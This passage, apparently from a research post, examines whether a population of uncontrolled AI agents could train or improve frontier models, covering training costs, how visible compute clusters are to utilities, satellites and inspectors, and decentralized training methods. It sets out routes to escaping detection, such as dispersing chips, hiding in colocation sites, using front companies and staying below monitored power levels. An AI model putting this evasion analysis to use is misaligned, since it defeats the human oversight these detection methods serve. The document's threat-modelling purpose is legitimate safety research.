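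Reinforcement learning is part of Anthropic's FLOP total, but it can make each FLOP more expensive because the model has to generate long answers to learn from, and generating text often leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. As an invented example, suppose half of the 10²⁶ FLOP went on reinforcement learning and the chips ran at 10% of their peak during that half. The whole run would then need about 174 million chip-hours and cost $512 million. Good engineering can raise utilization above 10%.

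Skipping the stage would save money but produce a much less capable model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The evaluators used different settings for different models, which could explain small gaps but is unlikely to explain one of twelve points. To get such gains, a developer needs someone to build thousands of tasks with reliable ways to check the answers.

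Ordinary text is easier to get. In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, a free collection of about 15 trillion tokens from the web, as much as Meta and DeepSeek used. A population training on 27 trillion tokens would have to find more text or repeat some, but a shortage of pre-training data is unlikely to stop it.

Developers also pay research staff. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that these staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models, including GPT-4, while energy made up only 2% to 6%. A population of AI agents would pay no salaries if its agents could do this work, but the agents doing it would occupy chips that could otherwise be used to earn money.

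### Why a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation to train. Efficiency had therefore doubled about every 16 months. Chips also got cheaper, and the two savings multiply.

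Language models seem to have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, on which GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They assumed that ability depends on training computing in this way:

ability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

The number k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the team looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same methods and mainly varied the amount of computing. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

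e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The uncertainty is very large, with a full range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The estimate is a factor of four with Llama 2, five with the original Llama and twenty with Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion in small runs as in large ones, which would not hold for Davidson's scale-dependent techniques.

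If rents stay where they are, the cost of matching the model that $205 million buys today would fall as follows:

| | At 4× a year | At 6× a year | At 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $205 million | $205 million | $205 million |
| In one year | $51 million | $34 million | $10 million |
| In two years | $13 million | $5.7 million | $0.5 million |

A population with only $20 million would have to wait about 16 months at the sixfold rate to afford the training run. It could probably download an equally good open-weight model long before then, so falling training costs matter more for a kind of model that nobody is willing to release.

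The price of the frontier does not fall in the same way, because developers use the better methods too and go on adding computing. Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone would have supplied about 0.3 of that. To get the rest from extra computing, developers would have had to multiply it each year by

e^((0.55 − 0.297) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 4.5.

At that rate, and with rents unchanged, the cost of a frontier run would rise from $205 million to $920 million after a year and to over $4 billion after two.

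Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the cost of frontier training runs may be growing more slowly now. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, attributes much of the recent improvement to algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, compared with the 54% that Ho and colleagues' numbers imply.

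This helps a population less than it might seem to. If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, keeping up depends more on finding them, and *My picture of the present in AI* counts computing for experiments among the things that research needs. The cost then shifts from the final run, which a rich population might afford once, to research, which it would have to pay for every month. Anthropic used nearly $10 billion worth of computing in the third quarter of 2026, enough for almost fifty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, though much of it served customers.

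### How far the savings become public

Methods do spread, because makers of open-weight models often publish detailed technical reports and anyone can inspect the released files to see how a model is structured. DeepSeek, for example, described in its report how it did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and allow faster arithmetic.

Governments might one day make more algorithmic advances public. backslashN points to Plan A, a proposal for international control of AI that would have developers share their advances. Plan A treated this sharing as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit it. If 10²⁶ FLOP or less is enough to train a frontier model, smaller clusters matter too, and backslashN worries that unmonitored computing may already be dangerous. Nesov is less alarmed because the most dangerous abilities may still require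 larger training runs.

For now, the leading developers keep a lot of information private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that the company said this was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". IT之家 reports that developers usually keep even the size of their training runs secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

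An outsider who uses 10²⁶ FLOP should therefore expect a weaker model than Anthropic would get from the same amount. If the outsider's methods are six months behind, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching Anthropic's result takes about 2.4 times as much computing, or $500 million. If they are a year behind, it takes six times as much, or $1.2 billion. A population a year behind with only $205 million to spend would get a model that Anthropic could train with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for $34 million. That model could still be a concern. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers apply from 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold it supported before.

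## How visible a large cluster is

A population that got hold of 29,000 H100s for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would still have to power, cool and repair them for 100 days without anyone stopping it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives figures for comparing such a cluster with smaller ones. An average American home uses 1.2 kW, a typical local supply line carries about 6 MW, and a technician has to make a repair by hand about once a year for every 16 chips.

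| | 8 chips (one server) | 1,000 chips | 29,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 kW | 1.4 MW | 40 MW |
| Homes using the same power | 8 | 1,200 | 33,000 |
| Share of a local supply line | 0.2% | 23% | nearly seven whole lines |
| Price at $40,000 a chip | $320,000 | $40 million | $1.2 billion |
| Hands-on repairs | one every two years | one every six days | five a day |

### Electricity

Whether an electricity company notices high use depends on the kind of customer. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, because they might be growing cannabis. One AI server in a house would use 10 kW, over two and a half times as much. The same load would be unremarkable in a workshop or an office block, since about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW.

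A 1,000-chip cluster is easier to spot by its pattern of electricity use than by the amount. A building's *load factor* is its average load divided by its peak load. Most businesses close at night, so theirs is typically about 0.5, while a cluster that trains around the clock stays close to 1. Parshall found that only 6 of 796 measured buildings averaging over 50 kW had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American commercial buildings of that size, a search of meter records would flag about 3,700, few enough for inspectors to visit.

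Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more pessimistic. They argue that a continuous load of 1 MW doesn't identify a data centre, because hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges also run day and night. Parshall's measurements suggest that few buildings draw power that steadily. But his 796 buildings were not a representative sample, and factories that never stop could add many more.

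Sensors higher up the grid could also detect a cluster when it starts or stops. Using measurements from the Caltech campus, Parshall calculated that 16 chips switching on would change the load by five to seven times the usual background variation, if the utility compared readings from meters at several levels of the grid. False alarms are the difficulty, because the United States has about 200,000 local supply lines, and even one false alarm a day on each would add up to 6 million a month.

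A cluster of 29,000 chips would need about 40 MW. The utility would have to plan for that load, because the substations that feed local lines mostly handle 10 to 100 MW. The cluster would also be one of a fairly small number of large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, with a range of 335 to 1,325.

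### Cooling, heat and buildings

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat makes large data centres recognisable from above. Epoch AI maps them from satellite images and public records. According to its *Methodology*, analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, all on one site. They count and measure the fans to estimate how much power the chips inside can use. Diesel generators also normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists their capacity. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten put the coverage of an earlier version at 15%.

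They also describe a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a small sample, but differences in cooling make the result plausible. A site with 10,000 chips usually has large cooling towers or water chillers, which are rare on buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

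Recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing where to look for one. Epoch AI learns of sites from sources such as company announcements, news reports and other databases, and it says it may be missing many below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. Today's public map could therefore easily omit an unannounced 40 MW site.

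Several studies examine whether a government could hide a cluster from treaty inspectors. Governments have far more resources than a population of weak agents would, so the findings give a rough upper limit on what the agents could hide. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered 100,000 H100s on the seabed. At a depth of 35 metres, the chips' heat would usually warm the surface by less than its temperature naturally varies, so thermal satellites would probably miss them. The construction work would be much easier to spot, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and they carry transponders that report their positions. Teague and colleagues concluded that an underground site or an ordinary industrial building would be easier for a state to use.

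Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement with existing technology or with heavy investment. A population of AI agents would have no state to build a hidden site for it, but it would also face no treaty inspectors, because the treaties these studies consider don't exist.

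### Purchases, network traffic and staff

Suppliers learn about a large cluster before anyone can photograph it. An order for one server is routine, but an unknown company that wants 1,000 chips has to explain where it got $40 million. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres also need many other specialised components, and that documents from the suppliers of those components could help reveal hidden sites. But the records have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have no traceable owner, and a cluster of 29,000 chips would be only 3% of those.

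A population with $200 million would have to rent the 29,000 chips instead. The chips would be in a building that is already publicly known, and the main observer would be the cloud company, which knows which account pays and how many chips run together. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, studied customers who split or modify a large job to avoid regulation, and concluded that cloud companies could probably detect them. The companies might not look, however, unless a rule required them to report such customers.

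Network traffic is the weakest sign at all three sizes. In ordinary training, the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the building, so an internet provider sees only occasional downloads and uploads. Training across several sites would send much more data over outside links.

Staff are harder to do without. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people who may know about a data centre, and proposes interviews and whistleblower programmes to reach them. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 29,000 would stop about 14 times a day, and one of 1,000 about once every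 two days. Parshall's repair figure implies that roughly a third of these faults need a technician, and every regular visitor adds to the risk of exposure.

### What illegal mining suggests

Cryptocurrency mining machines also run day and night and turn almost all their electricity into heat, so illegal mining gives some idea of how long large power users can stay hidden. Parshall's appendix collects cases of illegal mining from several countries, along with cases of illegal cannabis farms. He says an AI model wrote the appendix, so its figures deserve some caution.

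Between 2020 and 2025, Malaysia's national electricity company found 14,489 premises where people were mining cryptocurrency with stolen power, and it put its losses at 5.14 billion ringgit (about $1.2 billion). Its methods included watching for sudden rises in demand, checking meters for tampering and flying drones. In the Russian city of Makhachkala, investigators found 620 mining machines in the underground garage of an apartment block after residents complained about voltage surges.

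In Iran, an official estimated that 700,000 machines were still running after three years of seizures, using about 2,000 MW, enough to power fifty clusters of 29,000 H100s. Each machine used only about 3 kW, less than a third of what an AI server needs, so a country can evidently fail to stop a large load when it is made up of small pieces. In Kazakhstan, authorities stopped 106 mining farms that used an average of about 240 kW each, enough for roughly 170 H100s. None of the sites whose size the appendix gives comes near the 40 MW that a 29,000-H100 cluster would use, but the appendix lists only sites that were discovered.

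Detection can improve a great deal when a utility invests in it. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of 97 MW, at some 4,000 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, was catching perhaps a tenth of these sites each year. It then installed smart meters, and later compared the power entering each local line with what the meters of customers on that line recorded. Theft fell by more than 80%.

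However, nearly all the people in these cases were stealing power or running a business on a household tariff, which gave the utility a financial reason to look for them. Parshall notes that a cluster with a commercial meter and paid bills would be discovered only if a regulator asked for a search.

### Seen but not recognised

Many companies rent racks in a shared building instead of running their own data centre. Lawfare reports that this arrangement, called colocation, accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Tenants share the building's electricity, cooling and network connections, so the electricity company might see only the building's total use. To the landlord, a front company with 1,000 chips could look like any other start-up renting space. Epoch AI's analysts might have the building on their map, but they often can't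 tell who uses a site.

Thermal images can show whether a building is running. According to a March 2026 thermal review described in SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a finished 50 MW building was not operating five months after its reported start date. Power measurements can also show whether a site is training models or running inference, because the two draw electricity in different patterns. But many lawful companies train models, so to recognise a population's cluster, investigators would have to find out who controls the tenant and where its money comes from. They could do that at the few hundred largest sites, even if some have many tenants. It would be much harder across all data centres that draw more than 0.1 MW, of which there are 10,000 to 30,000 according to an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten.

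### Survival favours dispersal, training needs concentration

A population of agents that aims only to survive does best with many small sites, because each is hard to notice and losing one does little harm. In ordinary training, however, the machines exchange the corrections they have calculated and update the model together after each batch of data. This happens so often that developers want all the machines in one building.

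Staying small would make a large training run impractically slow. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost 1,000 years on one server and nearly eight years on 1,000 chips. But 1,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine and a half months. Nobody currently searches systematically for clusters of that size (1.4 MW), so a population of agents might train such a model unnoticed, though it would be well behind the frontier.

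Training methods that tolerate slow links between sites would ease the conflict, but every extra site gives inspectors another chance. Electricity records cannot reveal a small cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business, so Parshall calculates how many random inspections it would take to find one. Suppose there are S such clusters among N possible sites, and an inspector who visits the right site always finds the cluster. To have a chance g of finding at least one, inspectors must visit

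k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)]

sites. Parshall estimates that a two-year run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 131 clusters of 16 chips, and that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hold one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to make about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. The US workplace-safety agency makes around 30,000 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, which raises the number of visits to about 24,000 a year. If inspectors overlooked the cluster half the time, both figures would double. No American agency currently makes such inspections.

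## Training one model on scattered machines

Inspectors would have little reason to hunt for 131 scattered clusters unless those clusters could train one model together. Ordinary methods can't train a model across clusters linked only by the internet, because they need much faster connections.

In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a copy of the model and works through a different part of each batch of text. Each machine computes a *gradient*, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter. The machines average their gradients after each batch and change every copy in the same way, so none can start a new batch until the slowest has finished its part of the current one. In a data centre this cycle repeats several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

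A gradient takes up about as much space as the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips in one server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same building can exchange tens of gigabytes. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take about 5,000 years, because each of its roughly 235,000 updates would take eight days to exchange.

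### Letting each site work alone

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed that the machines should exchange updates much less often. Their method, whose name is short for "distributed low-communication", divides the work among sites that have fast links inside them and slow links between them. It repeats a cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Site i trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others. It ends up with new weights, θᵢ.
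3. The site sends out the difference between the two, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The system averages the differences from all k sites: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k.
5. An *outer optimiser* uses Δ to change the shared weights, every site receives the result, and the cycle starts again.

If the outer optimiser simply subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the average of the sites' weights. Douillard and his co-authors got better results with Nesterov momentum. It carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so the model keeps moving in directions that recur from round to round.

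In the main test, eight sites trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where a lower score means less uncertainty about the next token. Ordinary training with the same time and computing reached 15.30, with 500 times as many exchanges. The sites could exchange updates even less often, since doing so every 1,000 steps gave a perplexity only 2.9% higher than doing so every 50. But the models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters.

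Google has since removed some of the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the weights a piece at a time in the background while the sites keep training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a further version that combines whatever updates have arrived and lets a failed site catch up when it returns. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, it did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could carry on with fewer chips. Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

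A population of agents would benefit greatly from training that can tolerate missing sites. In the earlier example, a three-month run had a 5% chance of keeping all 20 cells of helpers working. About 17 cells would still be working at the end, so a run that could continue without the other three would probably finish.

### Bandwidth and memory for a large model

Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, its weights take up 200 GB, and a site with a connection of 100 megabits a second needs

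200 GB ÷ 0.0125 GB a second = 16,000 seconds,

or 4.4 hours, to send them. If the site compresses each number to 4 bits, the update shrinks to 50 GB and takes 67 minutes. With ten-second training steps, 500 steps take 83 minutes. A site that stopped training to send its update would therefore keep its chips busy only 56% of the time. One that sent the update in the background could keep them busy nearly all the time, provided it could download the new weights just as fast.

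Stronger compression shrinks the updates further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in an update and kept the rest for later rounds. Each number sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, or about 0.22 bits per parameter when averaged over all parameters. At that rate, an update for the 100-billion-parameter model would be 2.7 GB, which a site could upload in under four minutes.

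Memory use is harder to reduce. A common training method uses 16 bytes per parameter, so the model needs 1.6 TB at every site, which rules out televisions and home routers. Holding that much takes twenty 80 GB chips, which cost $800,000 per site at $40,000 each.

Engineers can avoid the limit by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine passes its intermediate results to the next, and corrections travel back along the chain. Avraham's team at Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. They split the model into seven stages of about 20 GB each and cut the traffic between stages roughly a hundredfold. The run took 40 days and produced 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have.

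In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a test in which his company, Macrocosmos, trained a 100-billion-parameter model by spreading three copies over 48 A100s in five American data centres. Each copy fitted on 16 chips, slightly fewer than the estimate above, and training ran about 65% as fast as on chips in one place. But the test lasted only two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens. At 9,000 tokens a second, training on a trillion tokens would take three and a half years.

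Home computers with good graphics cards could contribute to training, even if cheaper devices could not. Splitting a 100-billion-parameter model across devices with 4 GB of memory each would require at least 400 stages. Every batch would have to cross about 400 home connections and then come back, and switching off one device could interrupt the whole chain.

### The largest runs over the internet

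The table compares three pre-training runs over the internet with two in ordinary data centres. The FLOP figures come from the 6 × N × D formula, and the scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 33% |
| Consilience | internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24% |
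| Covenant-72B | internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67% |
| K2 | data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 66% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 66% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so Consilience had learned almost nothing that this exam measures. It did better on easier tests. Nous Research presented the run as showing that training over the internet works at that size, and said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would now concentrate on performance.

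Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that scattered sites can produce a decent model. Up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. Each site trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates with the others. The model was about as good as K2, which took slightly more computing to train, but it was not good by 2026 standards. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, compares it to LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023.

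Lidin and his co-authors report that each exchange took 70 seconds, with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second and downloads to 500. At those speeds, an exchange should have taken much longer. An update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB at their level of compression, which would take 143 seconds to upload, and downloading the other 19 updates would take about ten minutes. The sites may have had faster connections, since they were running expensive servers. But even at the stated speeds, the chips would have been busy more than 60% of the time, so slower links would have delayed the run without ruining it.

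The run was also fairly cheap. Judging by the batch size and the length of each round, training must have taken about 80 days. Cruz puts the price of an eight-chip B200 server at about $50 an hour, and an average of 16.9 sites contributed to each round, so the total comes to roughly $1.6 million. A population of agents might well be able to raise that much, but the resulting model would be much weaker than those it could download for free.

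Later projects in 2026 have not been larger. The Pluralis run trained on 500 billion tokens, using about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, and Orion's two days of training used less than 10²¹. A test called DiLoCoX trained a model with 107 billion parameters, but 0G, a company that promotes the method, says the test ran for only 4,000 steps over a simulated slow internet link.

The highest score came from a contest described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Contestants worked separately, each downloading the best version of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, trying to improve it on their own machines and sending back the result. If the result predicted text better than the current best version by a set margin, it replaced that version. After 70 days the model scored 75% on MMLU. However, contestants chose their own training data, and the organisers have not said whether it included questions from the tests.

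Such a contest needs very little communication, which might suit agents on widely separated machines. But it wastes most of the work. Only 203 of the 2,163 attempts replaced the existing model, and improvements that two contestants find at the same time are not combined as they would be in DiLoCo. Each contestant must also be able to hold the whole model. TAO Daily, a cryptocurrency news site, had reported plans for a version with a trillion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the one released in August.

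### The gap to frontier runs

Covenant-72B used about a two-hundredth of the computing in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the gap between internet runs and the very largest runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 1,000 times. It also estimated that the largest internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing fivefold. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close around the middle of 2031.

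Growth fell below that trend in the past year. If twentyfold growth had continued, the largest run would now have used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as Covenant-72B, and none of the runs above comes near that. One slow year is weak evidence against a trend that has lasted since 2020. But the early growth started from very small projects, and each further factor of 20 requires someone to find 20 times as many chips.

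The existing networks are far too small. Covenant's batch sizes and timings imply that it averaged about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 45 years. Epoch AI estimated 9 × 10¹⁷ for the same network, which seems too high, since a network that fast would have finished training Covenant-72B in six days. Even at that speed, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take three and a half years.

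Epoch AI looked at two older projects to judge how much such networks could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. An AI network of that size could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners own around $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that bandwidth probably won't stop training over the internet from reaching the frontier, but that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

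Both comparisons make gathering computing power look easier than it would be for a population of agents. Folding@home appealed publicly for help with medical research, and Bitcoin pays its miners. A population of agents could also pay for computing, but it would pay the same rental prices as everyone else and lose some efficiency by scattering the work.

How much it would lose is uncertain. Citing a later study of DiLoCo, Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect on quality as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, training on n sites needs

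1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much computing for an equally good model. That is about 1.6 times for 10 sites, 1.9 times for 29 and 6 times for 10,000. Google's newer version may lose less, because it matched ordinary training at sizes up to 9 billion parameters, but those tests used only eight sites.

By this formula, a run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP on ten sites with 290 H100s each would take about 157 days and cost $31 million, instead of 100 days and $20 million in one building. The extra time and money might be worth it to a population that wanted to avoid one conspicuous cluster. A run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP on 29 sites with 1,000 chips each would take about 190 days, and the rent would rise from $205 million to nearly $400 million.

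### Faulty and hostile machines

An open network has to cope with machines that drop out and people who cheat. Dropouts are now a fairly minor problem. Machines joined the Pluralis run 669 times and left it 607 times, yet the model learned almost as well as one the company trained conventionally. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and that it recovered once they removed the machines that kept failing.

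Cheating is harder to deal with. Some early systems handled failed machines but not hostile ones; *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes Learning@home this way. Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter training run to the public in June 2025, and it collapsed almost immediately, partly because of attacks. On networks that pay for contributions, people also have a reason to copy someone else's update and claim the reward.

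Covenant's organisers used a checking program called Gauntlet, which applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether predictions improve on a small sample of text. It also compares the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, which helps expose copying. The system scales down unusually large updates so that no single participant dominates the average. On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round, and the system used 16.9 of those updates.

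Cheating for rewards would be less of a problem for a population that controlled all its own machines. The bigger threat would be police or security researchers who took over a site and kept it running. A check like Gauntlet should catch an update that makes the model worse at predicting text, but it might well miss one that didn't affect those predictions and added a weakness that appeared only in particular situations.

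These networks also have central parts that somebody could shut down. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large American internet company. In the Pluralis run, a single program decided which machines could join, and Pluralis hosted the services that saved the model's progress. A population of agents could build replacements, but the sites would still need a way to find one another and exchange several gigabytes regularly.

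### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Pre-training is the hardest part of training to spread across scattered machines. Reinforcement learning is easier because much of the work is generating answers to practice problems, which each machine can do on its own. The machine then sends back the text and perhaps a score. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of the size of the 50 GB update in the earlier example.

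The machines that write answers also need less memory, because they only run the model. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so it fits on one H100, while training it takes about 512 GB. A smaller group of well-connected machines uses the scored answers to adjust the weights and sends out new versions. At 100 megabits a second, each new version takes 85 minutes to arrive, but the other machines can keep writing answers with the old one. According to Epoch AI, those machines are often two to five versions behind.

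The company Prime Intellect used this arrangement for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that more than 800 machines helped to train. The scattered machines did four times as much computing as the group that adjusted the weights, partly because the system discarded sets of answers the model couldn't learn from and had to generate others. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, which suggests that a company still prefers centralised training when it can get enough chips together.

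Even here, household devices would be of limited use. Zhou and Freeman's group of 15 TV boxes would take seven hours to write a 10,000-token answer, and the weights that produced it might be badly out of date by then. A few dozen scattered servers would be far more useful.

Other kinds of post-training also work over the internet. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model the company post-trained entirely on its own network of separate data centres. Like INTELLECT-2, the model started from weights that a large Chinese company had already paid to pre-train and released for anyone to download.

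## Improving open-weight models by fine-tuning and distillation

For a population that starts from released weights, the cheapest improvement is to download the next open-weight model when it comes out.

### Waiting for the next release

How much an agent gains by downloading an open-weight model depends on how far such models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

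The lag is smallest on the day a model comes out, then grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, and Raschka found that several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind at launch. A population of agents that relied on downloads would fall further behind between releases, partly catch up when a better model came out, and seldom get within two months of the best public model.

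Other measurements give longer lags. In May, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months on its own general index. Cybersecurity matters more to a population that breaks into machines, and there the gap is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

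The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be a better guide to how a downloaded model would handle unfamiliar work.

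### Hardware for the largest models

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.5 TB. Nineteen H100s could just hold them, but the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so three standard servers (24 chips in total) would be more realistic. Renting these at $2.95 an hour per chip would cost about $620,000 a year. At 8 bits per parameter, which usually loses less accuracy, the model would need five servers, and the rent would be just over $1 million a year. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so its 4-bit weights would fit on one server.

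Many agents can share one copy of a model, so a population would not need three servers for each agent. It could also pay Moonshot to run the model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as $10 per million output tokens. If we ignore the smaller charge for input, renting the three servers is cheaper only if the agents together produce more than about 2,000 tokens a second, day and night. Either way, all the agents would depend on an account or a few machines that outsiders could shut off.

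Agents that have to fit on a single chip can't use these models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Fine-tuning and distillation appeal to a population with little hardware largely because they can make such small models better at particular jobs.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

In fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt x and a good answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

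L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the good answer. A token to which the model gives a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gives 90% adds only 0.11.

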